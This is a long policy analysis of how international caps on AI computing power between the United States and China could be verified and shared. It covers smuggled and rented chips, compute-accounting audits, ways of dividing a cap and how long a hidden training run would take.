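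As the world's stock of chips grows, the chips already missing become a smaller share of it. Suppose a million H100-equivalents are missing today and officials track every chip made from now on. If the stock grew 2.5 times a year, the missing million would be 2 percent of it after one year and less than 1 percent after two. The missing share stays small only if tracking starts early, because each year of untracked sales adds more chips that could go missing than the year before.

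The planners do not assume they would find all computing capacity. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of them wrote that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. Their best guess was a 10 percent chance that such a project would match top human experts by 2040 without anyone detecting it. They put the chance that the deal itself would collapse or badly weaken by then at about 50 percent.

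### Smuggled chips

Export controls are the only real test so far of whether a government can keep track of AI chips, and smugglers have evaded them with many chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through 2025, about a third of China's total compute. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end is close to what Epoch could document from criminal charges and press investigations, and the rest allows for undetected smuggling.

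That range spans 1.3 million chips, more than four times the number Plan A could tolerate losing. Some of the untraced chips may have been smuggled into China. Epoch says 290,000 smuggled chips would equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal total close to the 1.12 million in the ownership data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. That figure probably did not include the smuggled chips.

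An agreement could make smuggled chips easier to find, because the Chinese government could learn which companies had bought them, and many are probably in ordinary commercial data centers. Beijing might declare them if it wanted the agreement to last, or if declaring them brought amnesty. But American inspectors would have no sales records to check the declaration against, so smuggled chips would be the easiest ones for China to leave out. American officials could still estimate how many it had omitted.

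### Consumer hardware

Koopmanschap and Barten leave phones and laptops out of their analysis. How much these devices matter depends on how well developers can train a model on hardware linked by ordinary internet connections. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run spread across separate locations was about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model's, and even that run used specialized AI chips.

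If production of consumer hardware were on course to double from its current level, Plan A would tax it through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. At present growth rates production would double in the mid-2030s, but an economy transformed by AI could reach that point sooner. Low limits would become hard to enforce earlier than high ones, since a fixed amount of compute gets easier to assemble from ordinary machines every year.

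### Capacity rented abroad

A company can use a chip without owning it or having it in its country. Controls on exporting American chips did not stop Chinese companies from renting them in data centers in other countries. A limit on the chips inside China's borders would have the same gap.

Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the US Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16, 2026 to limit this access. A data center anywhere in the world needs an American license if it serves companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other restricted countries and its capacity exceeds 12 million units of aggregate TPP. The rule takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, and data centers that already have such customers get 90 days from then to comply. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia,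 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, and so are the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Satellites can reliably find only data centers much larger than that, so the department will depend on license applications, the monthly reports and informers. It can impose import restrictions or stricter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

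The rule has the same weakness as other limits based on speed. An H20 scores only 2,368, so a data center could install about 5,070 of them before reaching the threshold. Together they would have eight times the memory bandwidth of 760 H100s. If the threshold applies to each data center, as Stan's description suggests, a Chinese company could also avoid it by renting 700 H100s at each of ten sites. Slow connections between the sites would hamper a large training run, but the company could easily answer customers' questions from all ten.

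A cap shared between rivals would also need a rule for rented chips. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from an American firm, the chips could count against the quota of any of the three countries. Counting them where they are located is easiest to verify, since inspectors can visit the building, but it would let a country exceed its share by renting chips abroad. Counting them by the user's country would prevent that, but the firm renting them out would have to know who its customers are and report them honestly.

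## Can dangerous computing be separated from ordinary computing?

Governments that find a data center and count its chips can tell how much computing it can do, but not what the computing is for. The chip count is enough for a cap on total capacity. A limit on use also requires someone to distinguish a customer's chatbot from an experiment on a stronger model when both run on the same chips. Political scientists have studied this general problem, including what information a government reveals when it allows inspections.

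### Telling uses apart

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so knowing that a technology is dual-use doesn't help much in judging whether governments can limit it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two scales instead. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one. It depends on how much the two versions differ physically, how much design and manufacturing they share, where and how their owners deploy them, and how fast an owner can convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

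When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to get closer to catch cheating. When a technology is everywhere, close inspection exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Governments can often cope with one of these obstacles. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both a "dead zone". They rated 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed over time, which gave them 29 cases:

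| Easy to tell apart? | Widely used? | Cases | Cases with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | 16 |
| No | No | 6 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 5 | 1 |

The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification. In this record, wide use alone never prevented an agreement. Governments reached one in only 4 of the 11 cases where the uses were hard to tell apart. The numbers are small, the two scholars assigned the ratings themselves, and victors imposed three of the 16 agreements on defeated countries.

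Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing long-range missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos while the larger space rockets launched from well-known sites, so the Americans stopped asking for inspections and the two governments agreed on limits. Anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from ordinary spacecraft. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

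Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. Their forecast concerns military AI systems, whose purpose inspectors could establish only by examining the software. They left microprocessors out of their data because these are components, not weapons, so their cases do not show whether a treaty that counts chips would work. They suggest that governments instead regulate what others do with AI, and admit that a government could then respond only after the damage was done. That might be tolerable for a cyberattack, but MIRI fears that nobody would survive a first violation.

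### What inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, analyze the cost of letting inspectors in. In their model, one state might arm and the other watches it. The watcher must have a good enough chance of catching a violation, but what it learns must not help it win a war. If the state that might arm admits no inspectors, a deal can hold only when

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

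Here δ is the discount factor from the oil example, k is the cost of trying to arm for one period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that spies or satellites reveal a failed attempt. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and G is what the cheater gains by being armed, compared with having no deal. The left side is the expected loss from exposure, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

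With δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 4, G = 14 and k = 0.2, the deal holds if τ is at least 0.22. If spies would notice only one attempt in ten, the state has to admit inspectors to make its promise credible.

But inspectors may also learn where to strike. At this discount factor, everything the two states are bargaining over is worth 20. Suppose the inspected state would get 3 from a conflict if it kept inspectors out. If the inspectors' findings raise the other state's expected value from attacking to 18, that state will keep the peace only if a deal gives it at least 18. That leaves at most 2 for the inspected state, so it does better by refusing inspections.

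Coe and Vaynman think Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, while Britain resisted them because they would expose its own weaknesses. Countries did agree to limit capital ships, because spies could check those limits. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

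Nuclear plants were easier to open to inspectors because they reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. Vaynman and Volpe cite West German officials who worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use inspectors for industrial espionage. The officials raised no wider military danger, and they saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. A large AI data center holds far more that its owner would want to protect, including research plans, customers' data and possibly military work. Daley's trap, in which fear of spying leads to weak inspections that feed suspicion, is an example of this trade-off between inspection and secrecy.

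### Ships, centrifuges and chips

The three technologies differ most in how quickly an owner can turn permitted capacity to a forbidden use:

| | What separates the uses | Time to convert | Capacity serving ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | Heavy guns and armor | Years, since a yard has to build a new ship | None |
| Centrifuge | Nothing on the machine, but inspectors can measure the gas | About 4 months to a first bomb's worth from 3.67 percent uranium, with 5,060 IR-1s and enough feed | Iran's permitted plant could supply about a twentieth of one reactor |
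| AI chip | Nothing on the chip | The time it takes to start another program | About a fifth at a leading AI company, in one illustration |

Vaynman and Volpe rate naval vessels as easy to distinguish from civilian ships and widely used. Shipyards built warships individually, with features merchant ships lacked, so spies could usually tell what was under construction. An inspector inside the yard would also have seen other military and commercial work, which helps explain why the 1922 and 1930 naval treaties had no inspections.

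Nuclear technology rates low on both scales. An American official wrote in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear plants from outside but could rarely tell what went on inside. Once inside, inspectors could measure the enrichment level. A limit on that level also gave them time, because a plant that began enriching beyond it still had months of work ahead.

The figure of one-fifth of capacity serving customers comes from an illustrative company in Larsen and Dean's proposal, not from measurement. How quickly capacity can be converted is easier to establish. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, in under three hours. Developing a stronger model takes much longer because researchers first have to run many experiments, but they need no new hardware to start.

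Even a meter that perfectly distinguished training from inference could not fully separate dangerous computing from ordinary computing, because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research through inference. A model puts the same kind of load on a chip whether it is writing code for a customer or for its own successor.

Engineers might still create a physical difference like the one missile silos provided. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favor restricting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. Text passes through the slow link easily because a page is only a few kilobytes. In training, though, chips have to exchange adjustments to the model's parameters, and one full set for a model with 100 billion parameters is 200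 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Slowing the links between small groups of chips works better for enforcing high limits on training compute than low ones. At full speed, an isolated group of 128 H100s would need about 250 years for a run of 10^27 FLOP but only three months for one of 10^24. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication. Slow links would not stop AI systems from doing research by inference, because the text and code they exchange need little bandwidth.

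### Logs in place of a physical mark

Without a mark on the chip, inspectors must rely mainly on records. Scher and Thiergart call the method compute accounting. A data center registers every job, inspectors check the register, and the owner shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things verifiers could check now or soon.

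A lower limit on the size of a run requires a more complete register. Suppose inspectors can't explain 6 percent of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s. At full speed, that much computing could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in two days, but a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than five years.

The most detailed plan for such records is the one that Larsen and Dean published in November 2026 with their 15 percent limit on capabilities work. Its main steps are:

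1. The company logs every job, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also records the code and data, the AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents that the job starts. For customers' work it records the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on the result. It keeps a transcript unless it has promised the customer not to.
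2. AI classifiers and human reviewers separate capabilities work from everything else, and the company estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. It adds an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work. It picks these at random, and projects that use more compute are more likely to come up.

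The random sample would be a strong check if readers could recognize a mislabeled project. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless computing were really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project 96 percent of the time. If the share were 2 percent, a single sample would catch one 45 percent of the time, and a year of samples taken every two weeks would almost certainly include one. But the company writes the descriptions, so a mislabeled project would be more likely to escape notice because its description was misleading than because it was left out of the sample.

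Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. A company could do forbidden work on computers outside the audit or describe capabilities research as something else, and staff could hide work from their leaders. They believe stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. They also want companies to publish the figures where misreporting carries a penalty, at first in the safety frameworks that California law requires and later in financial disclosures.

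Auditing between rival states is harder. An American auditor can read an American company's logs under American law, but Beijing would have little reason to trust the result unless its own inspectors could check it, which brings back the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning a sample of declared jobs in a data center that both governments trust, though they call such a facility "a tall order". Judging jobs from outside signs such as power use would reveal less, but they expect that a state could disguise its jobs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes equipment that would link each pass of data through a model to a particular machine and time. Several different trusted computers would repeat the calculations. To prevent leaks, the operators would wipe the memory and keep the system off outside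 networks. Scher and Thiergart stress that most of these methods need years of development, though governments willing to admit inspectors could do without some of them.

### Defining capabilities work

An auditor also needs to know what counts as dangerous. Larsen and Dean's broad category of capabilities work includes experimenting on algorithms and data, creating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports these. They concede that its edges are unclear, but argue that this matters little as long as nobody can use the exempt computing to advance capabilities much. Most of the difficulty in separating the two kinds of computing is in meeting that condition.

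A limit on training runs alone would be easier to define. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, objects that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while runs awaited approval, and that this accumulated progress could produce a sudden jump once regulators approved a run. Rivals could also steal the algorithms in the meantime. The limit therefore has to cover everyday research, where the boundaries are least clear.

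Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition. Limiting the activities it covers must slow progress substantially, companies must not be able to escape the limits by relabeling their work, and experts must mostly agree on how to apply it. They note that one simple definition, everything an AI company does, passes all three. That would turn a limit on how compute is used into something close to a capacity cap. They reject it because they want companies to spend the remaining compute on safety, and because public access to AI spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Instead they would count doubtful cases as capabilities work and ignore activities that use little compute. If their exemptions for narrow safety research and product development caused too many disputes, they would drop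 them.

Narrow definitions have undermined arms control before. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, recounts that governments banned poison gas before the First World War only if it was delivered by projectiles, and Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The paper also finds that complete bans on a weapon have generally held up better in wartime than rules allowing it in some circumstances. This favors a simple limit on the number of chips over a limit on their use, although the evidence concerns conduct in war more than limits on production.

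Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that a ban on certain AI abilities, backed by frequent audits and severe penalties, could work like the ban on fraud, which is illegal although no law lists every form it can take. This is a good argument within one country, but the United States and China have no shared court to decide whether an unclear case was a violation.

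Some researchers would instead bar a company's newest models from its AI research for a time, a rule known as a deployment lag. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic prefers this kind of rule to moving compute. Auditors would not have to classify every experiment, but Lifland points out that they would still have to tell internal work from customers' work and make sure nobody ran a newer model on hidden chips. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate a limit on research compute as similar to a lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

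### What a cap would cost ordinary users

A capacity cap avoids most of these disputes, but it takes computing from everyone. Larsen and Dean's example allows a rough estimate of how much. Their imaginary company spends 19 percent of its compute on customers and 66 percent on capabilities, counting customers' work that it later trains on. They then show the company spending 51 percent on customers and 20 percent on capabilities.

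The table sets the company's present compute at 100 units. It assumes that without a limit, compute would grow 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, and that the company keeps the same proportions unless a limit changes them.

| Limit | Customers now | Capabilities now | Customers in two years | Capabilities in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 66 | 119 | 413 |
| Total frozen at 100 | 19 | 66 | 19 | 66 |
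| Total cut to 30 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| Capabilities work held to 20 percent | 51 | 20 | 319 | 125 |

Cutting the company's total computing to 30 units and limiting capabilities work to 20 percent of its computing both reduce that work to 20 units at first, but customers get about nine times as much computing under the 20 percent limit. A freeze does not reduce customers' computing at first, but after two years they have less than a sixth of what they would have had without it.

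The estimate depends heavily on how the company responds. Under a capacity cap, a company that needed revenue might protect its customers' share of computing, while one that feared its rivals might give almost all 30 units to research. Under a limit on use, the extra computing helps customers only if they want it. A national cap would also apply to hospitals, banks and universities that do no frontier research, so ordinary users could lose more than the example suggests.

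A percentage limit permits more computing as the company buys chips, so capabilities work in the example returns to 66 units after about 16 months. Under the proposed 15 percent cap, that return would take about 19 months, or little more than a year for a company growing as fast as OpenAI did from 2023 to 2025. Holding capabilities work at 20 units for two years would require lowering the limit to about 3 percent. If Larsen and Dean's 6 percent error refers to a company's whole compute, the error would then be about twice the permitted amount of capabilities work.

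Lifland and colleagues would slow this erosion by having the government measure how capable the leading models are and adjust the required shares accordingly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a rising tax below that cap, and a separate limit on each training run in case companies evade the others. An absolute cap would not loosen as the company bought more chips, but auditors would still have to find dangerous work that made up a shrinking share of the company's growing total compute.

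A limit on use also has strategic appeal for the country with more chips. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could accept slower research because its larger advantage is in total compute, which can run AI workers across the economy and, if necessary, in the armed forces. But a company that had moved most of its chips to serving customers could move them back to research within a day.

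## Could the United States and China agree on shares?

A company can quickly move its chips back to research, so a country with ten times as many chips has an advantage even when a treaty limits how both countries use them. Beijing and Washington would therefore argue about the size of their chip stocks under almost any kind of limit.

### The present ratio

Most American estimates from 2026 put US AI compute at about 10 times China's. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) gave a range of 9 to 12 times in April. Parrack used 9 times in October, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, said roughly 7 times in November.

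A Chinese figure is very different. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a conference in September that the United States had 46 percent of global computing capacity and China 21 percent (Li 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*), a ratio of just over 2 to 1. Wu appears to be counting computers in general, while the American estimates count AI chips. If negotiators each used their own country's measure, their starting ratios would differ by more than a factor of four before bargaining began.

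Estimates that count only AI chips differ partly because of smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* attributes about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 to American cloud companies. China legally bought or made roughly 1.2 million, by Epoch AI's figures, so the American companies lead by 13 to 1. Adding smuggled chips lowers the ratio to 11 to 1 at the bottom of Epoch's range for smuggling, 9 to 1 at the middle and 6 to 1 at the top. Evidence on smuggling is still emerging. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

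Analysts also disagree about how many chips China makes. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could produce 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan compare Huawei's best chip with Nvidia's H200, which is about a third faster and does as many operations per second as an H100. On that basis, the two estimates differ by about 450,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of China's stock.

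Rented chips matter more than either. Chinese companies may be using from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents in American-owned clouds, though the upper figure is the maximum possible, not a best guess. Counting even the lower figure as Chinese instead of American changes the US-to-China ratio from 9:1 to about 6:1.

### Four ways to divide a cap

Suppose the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million, and that without a limit both stocks would grow 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales. The table shows how many million H100-equivalents each country could have under different rules, ignoring chips that wear out.

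| Rule | After one year (US / China) | After three years (US / China) | Ratio after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 25 / 2.5 | 156 / 15.6 | 10 to 1 |
| Freeze present stocks | 10 / 1 | 10 / 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 3, with the US held at 10 | 10 / 2.5 | 10 / 6 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Equal ceilings of 10 | 10 / 2.5 | 10 / 10 | 1 to 1 |
| Equal ceilings of 5 | 5 / 2.5 | 5 / 5 | 1 to 1 |
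| New chips limited to 2 a year each | 12 / 2.5 | 16 / 6.5 | 2.5 to 1 |

Under a freeze, nobody has to scrap anything. In the first year the United States forgoes 15 million chips and China 1.5 million, and after three years each has about 6 percent of what it would otherwise have had. Both countries give up the same proportion, but China stays at a tenth of the American level for as long as the freeze lasts.

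A fixed ratio does not limit total capacity, because both countries can grow together, so an agreement also needs a total. If the United States held its stock at its present size and the two countries adopted the 5 to 3 ratio that the United States and Japan accepted for battleships in 1922, China would give up nothing in the first year and would reach its limit of 6 million near the end of the second.

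The effect of an equal ceiling depends on where negotiators set it. At 10 million H100-equivalents, the United States scraps nothing and China can keep building for two and a half years. At 5 million, the United States must immediately scrap half its chips, which cost roughly $150 billion at 2025 prices. Google alone now owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

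A limit on new chips alone would leave existing chips in place. If each country could add 2 million a year, the United States would add 2 million in the first year instead of 15 million, while China, which would have added 1.5 million, would not be constrained until the second. After three years the ratio would have dropped to 2.5 to 1, but the American lead would have grown slightly, from 9 million chips to 9.5 million. Both governments could describe that as a success at home. If the quotas were instead proportional to present stocks, at 2 million and 200,000, the ratio would stay at 10 to 1.

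### Chips China cannot make

All of these results assume that China can get the chips its quota allows, but its own factories could not supply them. Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, which is unlikely to catch up by 2030, according to Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026). Even with deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts it at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. An Institute for Progress estimate, cited by David Feith on the Hudson Institute's site, puts Huawei's output at 1 or 2 percent of all American production.

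Assuming 4 percent, and with no limit, China would have about 6.8 million chips after three years if it had only its own, against 156 million for the United States. The ratio would have widened from 10:1 to 23:1. A freeze at 10:1 would then be a good deal for China, much as Japan's battleship ratio was better than it could have kept in an open race. But if the United States stopped at 10 million and China added 600,000 chips a year, China would have 2.8 million after three years, well below a ceiling of 5, 6 or 10 million.

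A generous ceiling could therefore be worth a lot to China or almost nothing, depending on what Washington lets Nvidia sell there. Rules issued in January 2026 allow Chinese customers to buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do. Phillips-Robins and Tan think this could mean sales of 2 million chips, which would roughly double China's stock.

They would rather have the US government choose a target ratio, perhaps 8 or 9 to 1, and sell only as many chips as keep it there. In the example, 8 to 1 would let China have 1.25 million chips against 10 million for the United States. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants sales to stop whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1, based on a yearly estimate by the intelligence agencies. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that one bad estimate would misdirect a year's worth of orders, and the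 chips would stay in service for years. Washington would impose either rule alone, and both proposals show how hard it would be to get the same politicians to sign a treaty with a ratio of 5 to 3.

### What each side would refuse

Many Americans who write about AI policy want the US lead over China to grow. Anthropic has urged policymakers to tighten chip controls while there is still time to "lock in" that lead, and describes a 2028 in which China is near the frontier as the bad outcome. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) is more open to slowing down, but only if Washington makes a serious effort to secure restraint from China in return.

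In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. This rules out an indefinite freeze, and probably any fixed ratio near the present one. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. In an earlier article, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model in January 2025, they called international collaboration the rational American response to China's progress.

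Some evidence supports their reading of Beijing. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a recent meeting in Beijing at which an American mentioned the nuclear cooperation that Washington and Moscow built up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the Chinese counterpart replied. China Books Review's *Before parity* likewise concludes from nuclear history that serious talks about control will have to wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. In the meantime, it recommends smaller commitments, such as a pause after any country's model clearly surpasses the rest, so that others can repair their defenses.

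The freeze arithmetic suggests that a threat to throttle China would probably work best while China still depends on foreign chips. It could also backfire, because leaders who put self-reliance first might respond by spending more on Huawei. Dave Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the Communist Party already regards technological self-reliance as essential to its survival. He thinks Chinese leaders could understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker AI of their own to a share in a stronger international system that inspects their laboratories.

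### Plan A's bargain

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, comes closest to offering China a way out of second place. One of its four principles is that companies in several countries should reach comparable abilities, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States has 80 percent of the world's compute before the deal, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent. By 2040 the split is 35, 20 and 45 percent, so the United States goes from having 10 times as much compute as China to less than twice as much.

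Under the plan, the American share of compute would fall, but the American stock would still grow more than 4,000-fold over the decade because total compute would grow about 10,000-fold. China's stock would grow 25,000-fold, bringing it near parity with the United States. Countries would also keep chips in "cold storage" in the old proportions of 80, 8 and 12. If the deal broke down, the two governments would destroy each other's newer chips, leaving only the stored ones and restoring the old American lead.

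Forethought doubts that the governments would destroy the newer chips, and if they kept them, China would enter the race in a far stronger position than it holds today. Even if the chips were destroyed, China would keep the algorithms that Plan A makes companies publish, and probably the latest chip technology. Forethought suggests considering the reverse of Plan A, which is to stop building chips and data centers at first and let AI improve slowly through better software. It also wants a plan that better preserves the present balance between the two countries. Freezing hardware would do that, but it would leave China at a tenth of the American level, which Goldstein and Salib say it will refuse.

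Friedman expects Washington to reject what the plan offers Beijing, and also doubts that an alarmed president could carry out the American side of the deal, since private companies own the data centers and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The designers' individual estimates of the plan's chance of happening range from 3 to 15 percent.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that Plan A gives the two countries no way to settle disputes short of destroying each other's chips. In the scenario for 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American ones want to ban it, so the US president calls Xi, and the two threaten and shout at each other until Xi gives way. The critic doubts that governments would put their economies at each other's mercy on those terms, and suspects that any procedure acceptable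 to one would be unacceptable to the other. One of the planners replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, that muddling through with full transparency would still be better than the present, and that they would welcome a better design.

MIRI's draft does have a procedure, in which the United States and China each hold a veto. This would give China an equal vote even with fewer chips, which might matter to Beijing. But the veto also makes the first set of shares very hard to change, which favors the country that starts with more. In OPEC+, one member recently held up new baselines for everyone.

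### What could make a rule acceptable to both

The same critic doubts that China will feel it needs a deal. The American lead in AI models is perhaps eight months, and China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. The planner replied that the country falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so Washington would become keener if China caught up. For a freeze to appeal to both at once, China would have to expect the chip gap to widen while the United States worried about losing its lead some other way. That combination is possible. Parrack calls the American lead in research illusory as long as China can steal or copy models, which export controls on chips don't prevent.

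An end date would address the "permanent" part of Goldstein and Salib's objection. The two governments could freeze the American stock and let China's ceiling rise on a schedule, with American companies selling the chips to fill it. In the example, raising the ceiling by 500,000 a year would give China 2.5 million chips after three years, a ratio of 4 to 1 in America's favor. Washington could stop the sales if inspectors found cheating, but it could not take back chips already delivered. This resembles the gradual approach Friedman prefers, with narrow obligations, reversible concessions, notice periods for withdrawal and export-control relief that depends on compliance.

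The governments could also set different shares for different kinds of computing, as the naval powers did with cruisers in 1930. Parrack's figures can be used to illustrate this, although he argues for American restraint, not a treaty. If China put half of its 1 million chips into AI research, both countries could accept a research ceiling of 500,000. The United States would then have 9.5 million of its 10 million chips left for other uses and China would have 500,000, a ratio of 19 to 1. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, so American research would slow by a smaller proportion than the cut in its research chips.

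China would get equality in the work most likely to lead to superintelligence, and the United States would keep its lead in the economy and the armed forces. Beijing might still regard a 19-to-1 ratio as second place. It would also have to trust that the other 9.5 million chips were not doing research, so the bargain would need Chinese inspectors, or equipment that China trusted, inside American data centers.

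## Would there be time to answer a breach?

A cap deters cheating when the other parties can detect a breach and respond before the cheat gets what it wanted. Chinese inspectors in American data centers, for example, would protect China only if their findings led to action in time. The negotiators of the Iran deal set its limits so that Iran would need a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and a similar calculation is possible for AI.

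For a limit on training, breakout time is the time from the start of a forbidden run to the finished model. After that there may be nothing left to stop, because a model is a file. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the size of the top downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Destroying the data center after the run would therefore not undo the breach.

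### How long a forbidden run takes

The length of a run depends on how many operations it needs and how fast the chips perform them:

time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of the time they are busy)

If a government hid 10,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s and running half the time, together they would average 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take 2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 230 days. The other times below are calculated the same way.

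| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 230 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 230 days |
| 1,000,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 23 days |

MIRI's draft would let anyone keep at most sixteen chips outside a declared site, and those chips would need four years to reach its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The hidden 10,000 chips would pass that ceiling in a little over two days. But MIRI set the ceiling deliberately low, so a run could pass it without reaching what it was meant to prevent, and 10^26 FLOP is only an illustration of a dangerous run. Experiments and failed runs would lengthen all of these times.

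A hidden site is hard to find, but it works slowly. Inspectors can easily watch a declared site with a million chips, but it could do the 230-day run in a little over two days. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside the staff would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved run. Even if they noticed the run as soon as it began, they would have only about two days to get someone to stop it.

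The Iran deal allowed about three months to get inspectors into a suspicious site and then restore UN sanctions. On that timetable, the other parties would have about 140 days to become suspicious of the hidden cluster.

### Better algorithms shorten the time

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold in a year, the 230-day run would take 77 days. The three-month timetable would then be too slow even if someone noticed the run on its first day.

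The threefold figure in MIRI's draft comes from work described in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That work found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months (95 percent interval, 5 to 14 months). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study.

Newer estimates are higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted trend lines through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The result was 16 or 60 times a year, depending on how the lines were averaged, and MIRI expected about 20 for the following year, with an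 interval of 2 to 200. In October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* found that sources still disagreed by an order of magnitude.

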